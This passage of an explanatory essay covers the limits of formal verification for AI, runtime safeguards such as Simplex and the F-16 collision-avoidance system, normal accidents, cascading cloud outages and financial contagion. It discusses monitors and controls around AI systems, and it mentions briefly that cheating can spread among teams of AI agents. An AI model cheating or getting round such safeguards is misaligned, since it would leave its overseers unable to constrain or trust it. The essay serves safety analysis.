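In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that only formal proof can guarantee that AI stays under control once it becomes more capable than people. Their reason was that no system, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. They expected AI to find the proofs, which people could then check with simple, trusted software. Where a neural network is too opaque to verify, they proposed extracting what it has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code.

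*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out three components that such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome. The scheme resembles the one for the counter, except that the model has to include the world outside the computer.

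Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of bodies or societies accurate enough to support proofs about the threats people worry about most. For a machine that makes DNA to order, for example, engineers could prove that the software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, they would need a definition of harm and a way to calculate what any new sequence would do inside a human body.

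John Fox raised this objection in 1993, before the proposals were made. In a passage that MIRI quoted, he wrote that such guarantees are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards, and that every real system is to some extent open to unforeseeable events. Researchers at a workshop behind the report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill can be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

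One reply is to prove something narrower, such as that the DNA machine follows its list or that an AI system can send data only through one channel. Such a guarantee is worth having even if it does not rule out all harm. Another is to use cautious models, which allow for their own uncertainty and count an action as unsafe unless the proof shows otherwise. This makes the guarantee more believable but the AI less useful, since a cautious enough model would forbid almost everything. De Moura replies that a public specification at least opens the value judgements in it to scrutiny, although he grants that it does not settle them. These are good reasons to verify the software around an AI system, but they do not supply a specification for an assistant that gives strangers advice on any subject. Dickson's objection seems right for such systems.

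Proofs about the networks themselves are also limited by size. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is either on or off, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had only 300 such units, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but their method, Reluplex, avoided examining most of them. Newer tools handle much larger networks by calculating limits on what each layer can produce. Since 2022 the field's annual competition has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is still far fewer than a large language model has.

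Formal verification of a neural network usually tries to prove that no small change to one particular input, such as slightly brighter or darker pixels, will change the network's answer. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these have no formula. For example, a tool cannot prove that a network recognises pedestrians, because nobody has defined mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

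## Simple safeguards around complex components

When engineers cannot prove a complex component correct, they can sometimes put a small, proved one around it. Sha (2001) named this approach in the title *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast, unverified one and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. The two run in separate virtual machines, so a fault in the fast program cannot corrupt the slow one. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any. Without this restriction, the fast program could pass a check for correct order by returning 1, 2, 3 for any list. The component then goes through the list once to check its order. If the order is wrong, or the fast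 program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The answer is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

### The switching rule

Sorting is an easy case because software can check the answer before anyone uses it. In flight, there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks where the command would lead. A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, and a monitor switches to a simpler controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover.

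A car approaching a wall shows how the rule works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this case to separate states that are merely allowed from states that are safe. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is going to. If the brakes slow the car by *a* metres per second every second, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At distance *d* from the wall it is safe only if *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

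1. It measures the car's distance and speed.
2. It calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later if it followed the main controller's command.
3. If the car could still stop from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise it applies the brakes fully.

Suppose *a* is 5 and the main controller keeps the car at 20 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 43 metres from the wall, the next position would be 41 metres, so the monitor passes the command on. At 41 metres, the next position would be 39 metres, which is too close, so the monitor brakes immediately and the car stops one metre from the wall. If the monitor had checked only the current position, the car would have reached 39 metres before braking and hit the wall at about 3 metres per second.

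This calculation doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the controller could be a person, ordinary software or a neural network. This independence is the design's main attraction because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the safeguard gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers can change that controller without repeating the proof.

The calculation depends on the brakes. On a wet road that halved their effect, the car would need 80 metres to stop, and under the same rule it would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this by adding a buffer or calculating every position the car might reach under bad conditions.

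### A safeguard with a record

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a standard for its use in unmanned aircraft. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex software for normal flight and a backup based on control laws from the Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within limits the backup can handle. Sha calls the backup simple in the sense that engineers had little left to check after 25 years of use, rather than in the sense that it has few parts.

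On the F-16 fighter, the complex controller is the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path comes within a set buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

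In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed repeatedly for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, though that count is several years old. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three-quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of these. Both organizations helped develop the system, but cases like the one in Arizona leave little doubt that it saves lives.

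Only part of Auto GCAS is simple. Lockheed Martin describes the algorithms as complex, and they need precise navigation and terrain data. But the F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

### The cost of false alarms

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions last. The system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. Pilots must be able to interrupt it and switch it off.

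Some arithmetic shows why this order makes sense. Suppose an aircraft would crash once in 100,000 flight hours without a safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 98% of those crashes. Suppose the safeguard also takes over needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in a hundred of these false alarms causes a crash. The false alarms then add one crash per 100,000 hours, so the aircraft crashes slightly more often than it did without the safeguard. In general, the safeguard helps only if *c*(1 − *m*) > *fh*, where *c* is the crash rate without it, *m* is the fraction of those crashes it misses, *f* is the rate of false alarms, and *h* is the probability that a false alarm causes a crash. Since real emergencies are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

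False alarms also lead people to disable the safeguard. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. To find out how long the system should wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground, since an attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then.

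Waiting longer to intervene reduces false alarms but leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path. Pilots can therefore choose between a normal buffer and a smaller, less protective one for low flying. The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Lift doors, for example, can reopen needlessly many times a day with little harm, but they must not close on someone.

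### Safeguards for learned controllers

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards around neural networks that controlled two real machines. One network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The researchers estimated the region from which a simple controller could bring the pole back upright, and calculated an index that was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the region's edge. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. After a hard push, the network drove the pole towards instability and the simple controller recovered it.

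The other network steered a rover along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safeguard limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the safeguard slowed it near the walls and it finished the course.

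The safeguard ran in an isolated part of the computer with no internet connection. It measured distances with a laser scanner rather than the camera, because judging distance from images is less reliable. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small to avoid many false stops. They also acknowledged that the arrangement made the hardware and software considerably more complicated. The demonstrations used two machines, which is too few to give a failure rate.

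*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) went further by retraining the network during use to make it safer. The fallback controller doesn't have to be simple either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the advance proof of the fallback controller with checks during operation. The fallback controller proposes a path to a safe state, and the monitor checks it. If the controller fails to find a new path that passes, the machine follows the last path that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still has to be trustworthy, as Lean's kernel does.

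### Four conditions

The safeguard for the car works because four conditions hold. If any of them fails, so does the guarantee.

The monitor must be able to measure the danger. Distance and speed are enough to tell whether a car can stop. But Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that engineers cannot monitor every property they have proved, because some depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour and others take too long to calculate.

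The safeguard also needs a safe state to fall back to. A car can stop and a drone can hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in airspace known to be clear. Sha describes a hospital pump that gives patients a potentially lethal painkiller when they press a button. The pump can refuse another dose, which may leave a patient in pain but alive.

The system needs enough time to reach a safe state. If a car is travelling at speed *v*, and its brakes respond after a delay of *t* seconds and then slow it at a rate *a*, it needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², a one-second delay increases the distance from 40 metres to 60. The monitor then has to intervene earlier, when the main controller might still brake in time, so there are more false alarms.

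Finally, the safeguard must not fail together with the component it guards. Isolating the software prevents one fault from corrupting both, but they may still share a sensor. If that sensor reports that a wall 30 metres away is 100 metres away, neither the main controller nor the monitor will brake. A false reading can also make a safeguard cause an accident. The developers of Auto GCAS had to make sure a navigation failure could not make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests its own equipment and stays off if it finds a fault. The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked such a check.

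Even when all four conditions hold, a safeguard adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

### General-purpose AI

Zheng and colleagues distinguish a controller's capability from its authority. A model may be able to plan almost anything, but a safeguard can restrict which of its plans take effect. This works best for actions that must pass through other software.

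Suppose a company lets an AI model buy supplies with a card limited to $500 a month. Before any money moves, the card issuer can add up the payments and refuse any that would exceed the limit. The model cannot alter the issuer's software, so the limit holds however complex the model is. Bank regulators use a similar limit when they require a minimum amount of capital even if a bank's own risk model produces a lower figure. The AI model could still waste the full $500. If the company gives separate cards to 100 models, it could lose $50,000 a month, so it also needs a limit on the total.

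Speed limits on robots also satisfy the conditions, provided that stopping is safe. Permissions satisfy them when the harm comes from the access itself. For example, a model without permission to delete files cannot delete them. But permission to send email allows both honest and fraudulent messages. Software can check the address fairly easily, but it has no comparable way to check whether the message is true.

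Advice does not meet most of the conditions. *Science of Safe AI* describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots, and notes that monitoring works less well because the correct answer is usually unknown at the time. Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital. A monitor would need the diagnosis to detect a dangerous answer. Refusing to answer is not a safe fallback, because the person may stay at home. Always recommending hospital would be safer for this person, but it would recreate the false-alarm problem by filling emergency departments with healthy people. A second language model could check the answer, but it may make the same mistake if it was trained on similar text.

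Hospitals that use AI to read scans usually rely on a doctor to catch its errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that this differs from normal practice for safety-critical systems, where developers have to show before deployment that the system is safe without human intervention.

In research, the danger of a result may depend on what other people do with it years later, and nobody can withdraw a method once others have read it. Persuasion has no simple measurement, such as distance to a wall, for a safeguard to check. Each message can be accurate and polite while the series as a whole misleads, and someone who now believes a falsehood has no reason to complain.

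Designers can sometimes place the safeguard later, at the point where someone acts on the advice. A chatbot might tell a hospital patient to keep pressing the button for more painkiller, but a pump that limits the dose would still protect the patient. Most advice, however, is not carried out through a device with this kind of limit.

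## How coupling turns small faults into large failures

A safeguard prevents some failures, but it is also one more part that can interact with the others. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Accidents often involve three or more parts, and a hundred parts form 161,700 groups of three. In most of these groups the three parts never interact, but designers have to work out which ones do, and they cannot examine every group.

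Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes how a system of verified components can still fail. For example, engineers might prove that components A and B together meet one requirement, and that A and C together meet another. But C may also disturb the exchange between A and B in a way nobody considered. The system then breaks the first requirement, even though A and B behave correctly and C meets its own requirement.

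### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have accidents in which small faults become large failures. He classified systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see, often because one part serves several functions. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part reaches others before anyone can step in.

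| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable interactions** | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow thought that only systems with both tangled interactions and tight coupling were bound to have what he called normal accidents. These accidents follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. A university has tangled relations between its departments, students and funders, but it is loosely coupled, since it can usually put off a decision until next week. A dam is tightly coupled and can collapse quickly, but engineers understand fairly well how that would happen.

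His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked filter probably let water into the compressed-air lines that controlled some of the plant's valves. The main pumps that removed heat from the reactor's cooling system stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and a paper tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this.

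The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which should have closed after a few seconds but stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

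Emergency cooling also started automatically, but the operators' instruments showed that the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, was filling up. Normally this meant that the reactor had plenty of water, and the operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. In fact, steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank while the reactor ran dry. About half of the core melted, though the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

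None of the initial faults was serious alone. They did so much damage because they affected one another through connections the operators could not see, and because a hot reactor leaves little time to work out what is happening. Perrow also thought that no way of organising the staff could solve this, because people on the spot must use their own judgement to handle surprising interactions, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a rehearsed central plan. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

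Perrow argued that added safety devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, the builders added zirconium plates as extra protection against a meltdown. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Safety devices can also tempt people to take more risk, as when ships with radar go faster in fog.

A later accident among Rushby's examples involved two safeguards that would each probably have worked alone. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. Both had a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. The device on a Russian airliner told its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, also descended, following its own device. The collision killed 71 people.

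These cases show that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent. The system that pulls F-16s away from the ground has saved a dozen aircraft, and collision-warning devices have also prevented crashes. Perrow's argument adds another risk, besides false alarms, to weigh against the crashes prevented. A safeguard may create a new interaction, and engineers cannot easily estimate the risk of an interaction they have not thought of.

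### Replies to Perrow

A group of researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that ran dangerous, complicated operations with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Several people watch each step, and even the most junior sailor must halt a landing if they see danger. In busy periods, decisions pass from senior officers to whoever knows most about the problem. So the crews switch between central and local control, which Perrow had thought organisations could not combine.

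Their safety comes from more people, more communication and constant practice, so it is hardly an argument for simplicity. This approach is also expensive, and a navy can rehearse landings far more often than a power plant can rehearse a meltdown. In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan (1993) tested both views against records of the American nuclear forces, which had strong reasons to be reliable. He found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba for extra warning. Its operators reported a missile heading for Florida because they had mixed up a test tape with a real satellite. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's view.

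The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues disagreed with both sides. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), they argued that both treat a system's design as fixed, although designers can change it. For instance, air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart to loosen the coupling between them. They also distinguished reliability from safety. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs in 1999, the movement probably produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. The software then switched off the engines, as its requirements specified, while the craft was still about 40 metres up. No part had broken, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

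Leveson's method, system safety, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers list the conditions that must always hold, such as "the engines stay on until the craft is on the ground". They then ask what enforces each condition, what information that enforcement relies on, and how that information could be wrong. This is more useful than Perrow's diagnosis to people who build systems, because it directs attention to particular connections. But it depends on engineers thinking of the right conditions.

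Researchers also disagree about how many of these accidents were impossible to foresee. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls it a common misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island came from inherently unforeseeable interactions. It argues that people usually knew of the hazard beforehand and organisations failed to act on it. The findings of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island support this view. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged colleagues to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

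Perrow accepted that most accidents have more ordinary causes, and he did not count Chernobyl or the *Challenger* explosion as normal accidents. His theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and because an investigator who looks hard enough after an accident can nearly always find a surprising interaction. The mechanism he described is real, but his evidence doesn't show that such accidents are inevitable in any particular kind of system.

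Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment describe one component, so they do not establish that the system around it is safe. In their view, treating a large model as a single part packs many components and human decisions into one without reducing their interactions. Teams of agents add interactions that a test of one agent cannot reveal, such as cheating that spreads from one agent to another.

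### Failures that outlast their cause

In large computer services, a failure can continue after its cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which drew on years of running such services. A trigger briefly overloads the system, and the overload starts a feedback loop that creates enough extra work to keep the system overloaded after the trigger ends.

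Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, illustrate this with a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700:

1. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600.
2. Requests start to queue, and the programs that sent them stop waiting and send them again. The load doubles to 1,400.
3. The background task ends and capacity returns to 1,000. But the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep repeating them.

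The service could easily handle the original demand of 700 if the repeats stopped. But it is sensible for each program to repeat an unanswered request, because networks do lose messages. The service recovers only if something breaks the loop, usually engineers turning away a large share of the requests for a while.

Operators knowingly accept some of this risk because it saves money. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers put a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of it, and the cache handles 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but the database has only one-tenth of the capacity it would need without the cache. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database, which may be too overloaded to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

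Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and identified about 20 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, such failures accounted for at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers' mistakes and undetected bugs triggered about 45% of the failures, and sudden increases in load were involved in about 35%. Repeated requests kept more than half of the failures going. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge which failures qualified. Companies also rarely publish reports on small failures.

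The same pattern occurs outside computing. Brooker (2021) considered the work important but thought that Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty, since people who study control systems, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. These failures are harder to predict than to explain afterwards. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose combining mathematical models of queues with simulations to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. Each program in the loop may already be easy to understand, and this approach would make the interactions between them legible too.

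### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025 combined several of these mechanisms. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* says it affected more than 1,000 companies and led to over 4 million user reports. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services in northern Virginia relied on.

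One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in different places and put these plans into effect. AWS ran three so that the system would keep working if one or two failed. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. When it finished, it deleted plans that were much older.

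On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date. A second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan, which the slow one overwrote with its old plan. During its clean-up, the second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address had no machines behind it. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair, so people had to fix it.

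The race required more than one Enactor, so the duplication that protected AWS against a broken Enactor also created the interaction that caused the outage. AWS still had good reason to run more than one, because any fault in a single Enactor would have stopped the updates. AWS could have kept all three and blocked the old plan by repeating the check immediately before each change, as part of the same operation.

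Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but customers still could not start new virtual servers. The software that manages AWS's physical machines has to check in with each one every few minutes and record that it is in charge of that machine. Those records depended on DynamoDB and had gradually expired during the outage. When the database came back, the management software tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, which added more renewals to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management software to empty its queues, and by 5:28 am it had renewed every record.

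A backlog of network settings then delayed the new servers' connections for hours. A safety mechanism made this worse. AWS regularly tests the machines that distribute traffic and removes any that seem unhealthy. Because the settings had not arrived, some working machines failed the test, passed the next one and then failed again. The extra work slowed the testing system, which then took even more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. New servers started normally again by 1:50 pm, more than eleven hours after the original fault was repaired.

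Only the three-hour collapse of the management software clearly fits the definition of a metastable failure. The later delays came partly from a backlog that shrank as engineers worked through it. Even so, most of the outage happened after the initial cause was gone.

Loose connections protected some customers. Servers that were already running carried on normally because they did not need DynamoDB. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those. But some users of Redshift, another AWS database, could not run queries anywhere in the world, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Virginia. The website for support requests moved to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users because a supporting system returned incorrect responses, and the designers had only prepared for it not responding.

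AWS's remedies mostly loosened couplings, though they also add rules and parts. AWS promised to limit how much capacity the health tests could remove at once, to slow incoming work when a queue grows, and to test the recovery procedure that had collapsed.

A large outage of Microsoft's email service in November 2026 followed a similar course. According to Microsoft (2026), a hidden defect made servers freeze under heavy load, and the service automatically moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which had the same defect. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that at the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in the affected network gateway stopped responding. The defect had been present worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. It took effect when three normal events coincided: planned maintenance, a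 transfer of traffic from another Microsoft product, and the busiest hours in North America. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* adds that users' devices attempted up to 68% more connections than expected, which threatened to overwhelm servers as they came back online.

### Banks that share losses

Extra servers protect a service only while the remaining ones can absorb a failed server's share of the work. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 85. If one fails, the other nine receive about 94 each, which they can handle. If two fail, the remaining eight receive about 106 each, which is more than they can handle, and the whole service can collapse. Banks that lend to or insure one another share losses in much the same way.

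In a hypothetical system of ten banks, each has a buffer of 5, which is the loss it can bear before it fails. One bank suffers a loss, which is either borne by that bank alone, shared within its group of five, or shared equally among all ten.

| Size of loss | Failures if banks are isolated | Failures with two groups of five | Failures if all ten share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
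| 60 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

When all ten banks share a loss of 30, each loses 3 and none fails. When they share a loss of 60, each loses 6 and all ten fail, whereas only one would have failed if the banks were isolated. The full network is the safest for any loss up to 50 and the most dangerous for anything larger. If losses are always either 30 or 60, sharing leads to fewer failures on average as long as losses of 30 are more than nine times as common as losses of 60. But an economy can replace ten banks that fail one at a time more easily than ten that fail at once, so the average number of failures understates the harm from sharing.

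More realistic models have the same threshold. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) simulated 1,000 banks linked at random by loans. Each bank had lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal amounts and had a buffer worth 4% of its assets. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets if one defaults, so it fails. A bank with ten borrowers loses only 2% and survives, but it would fail if three defaulted, because it would lose 6%. Gai and Kapadia then made one bank fail and tracked the effects on the others.

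With very few links between banks, one bank's failure could not spread. As the number of links grew, contagion became more likely, then less likely because most banks could survive one default, but it never became less severe. Near the highest number of links at which contagion still occurred, it broke out in at most five of 1,000 runs, but every bank failed in each of those. The links usually helped banks absorb a loss, but once enough banks had failed, they carried several losses to the same bank. An observer might see hundreds of failures cause no contagion and conclude that the system was safe.

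Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved a similar result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. They compared a ring, in which each bank owes money only to the next, with a complete network, in which every bank owes money to every other. When shocks are small, the complete network is the most stable and the ring the least. Once shocks exceed the spare funds in the system, the complete network becomes as fragile as the ring. A network of weakly connected groups then does better, because the losses don't reach some banks and outside creditors bear more of them.

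Haldane, a Bank of England official, and May, an ecologist who had derived a condition for the stability of large ecosystems, built on these ideas in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011). They added ways for trouble to spread without any default. When a failing bank sells its assets, their price falls, and every bank that holds the same assets takes a loss. Fear also leads banks to stop lending to one another. Each bank may have reduced its own risk by diversifying, but if all of them diversify in the same way, they hold the same assets and can fail together. Haldane and May recommended larger buffers, especially for the most connected banks, and dividing the system into compartments.

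The 2008 financial crisis fits these models only partly. A highly connected system that had coped with smaller shocks came close to collapse when losses on American mortgages exceeded what it could absorb. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, a money market fund that had lent it $785 million could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then withdrew their money from similar funds until the US government guaranteed the funds.

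However, Lehman's default did not directly topple other large banks one after another, the way defaults do in Gai and Kapadia's simulations. Most of the damage came because banks had made similar investments, relied on short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing, and sold the same assets at the same time. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, found that defaults are unlikely to spread far unless something else, such as falling prices or a loss of confidence, amplifies the losses. Governments also intervened before anyone could see how far the defaults would have spread. The US central bank lent $85 billion to AIG, which had insured many banks against investment losses. The crisis is therefore good evidence that shared exposures and runs are dangerous, but rather weak evidence about which pattern of loans between banks is safest.

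### Systems tuned to expected shocks

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle (1999) proposed a more general explanation in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. They argued that tuning a system to withstand expected disturbances, whether by design or evolution, makes it fragile to others. They modeled a forest on a grid, where sparks fall more often in some places than in others and a fire burns every tree connected to the one it starts from. A designer leaves gaps between the trees to save as much timber as possible on average. The best designs have many small compartments where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare, so most fires are small but a few are enormous.

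A smaller version shows the downside of tuning. Suppose a forest has two halves of 90 hectares each, firebreaks can divide it into 12 compartments in total, and each fire burns one whole compartment. Nine out of ten fires start in the western half. Average loss is lowest with nine compartments of 10 hectares in the west and three of 30 in the east, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 hectares per fire. With 12 equal compartments, each fire would burn 15 hectares.

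If the climate changes and nine out of ten fires start in the east, the tuned forest loses an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 hectares per fire. The equal layout still loses 15. Both have twelve compartments, so counting compartments would not show which is fragile. The difference depends on how closely the layout follows an assumption about where fires start.

Carlson and Doyle later argued that most of the complexity in aircraft and living cells exists to protect them against disturbances, and they did not conclude that designers should prefer simpler systems. An airliner without its control systems would have fewer hidden weaknesses, but it would fly badly in ordinary weather. Adding a cache to the database is a similar choice, since the database serves ten times as many users whenever the cache works.

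The fragility also depends on the designer's goal. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion*, changed the goal in Carlson and Doyle's model so that one very large fire counted as worse than several small ones that burned the same total area. The best design then had a much lower chance of a disastrous fire. In the 180-hectare forest, a designer with that goal might choose equal compartments, which raise the average loss from 12 hectares to 15 but cut the largest possible fire from 30 hectares to 15.

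## Diversity and stability in ecosystems

Forests, grasslands and coral reefs have far more interacting parts than most machines, and nobody designed them. Many ecologists once believed that the most diverse of these ecosystems were also the most stable. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that when food energy can reach a predator by many routes, losing one prey species matters little because the predator can eat the others. Charles Elton argued in 1958 that pests and invading species do more damage in simple communities, such as a forest planted with a single species, than in varied ones.

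MacArthur's reasoning resembles the engineer's case for duplicate parts. He considered how a community can make up for a loss, but links between species can also spread a disturbance. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby simulated systems with randomly connected parts and found that stability depended on how many of the parts were connected. Robert May, who later studied banks with Haldane, worked out a general limit for stability in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972).

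### May's criterion

May considered a community in which every population has a steady level, and asked whether the populations return to those levels after a small disturbance. The argument has four steps:

1. Without other species, each population would return to its level at a rate *d*, because crowding holds back a large population and a small one has food to spare.
2. Each species affects any other with probability *C*. The strength of the effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so it is as likely to help as to harm.
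3. In a community of *n* species, about *nC* others push on each one. Some push up and some push down, so their combined push grows only with the square root of their number. Its typical size is σ√(*nC*) times the size of the disturbance.
4. If the return rate *d* is greater than this push, the disturbance dies away. If the push is greater, some combinations of rises and falls reinforce themselves and grow.

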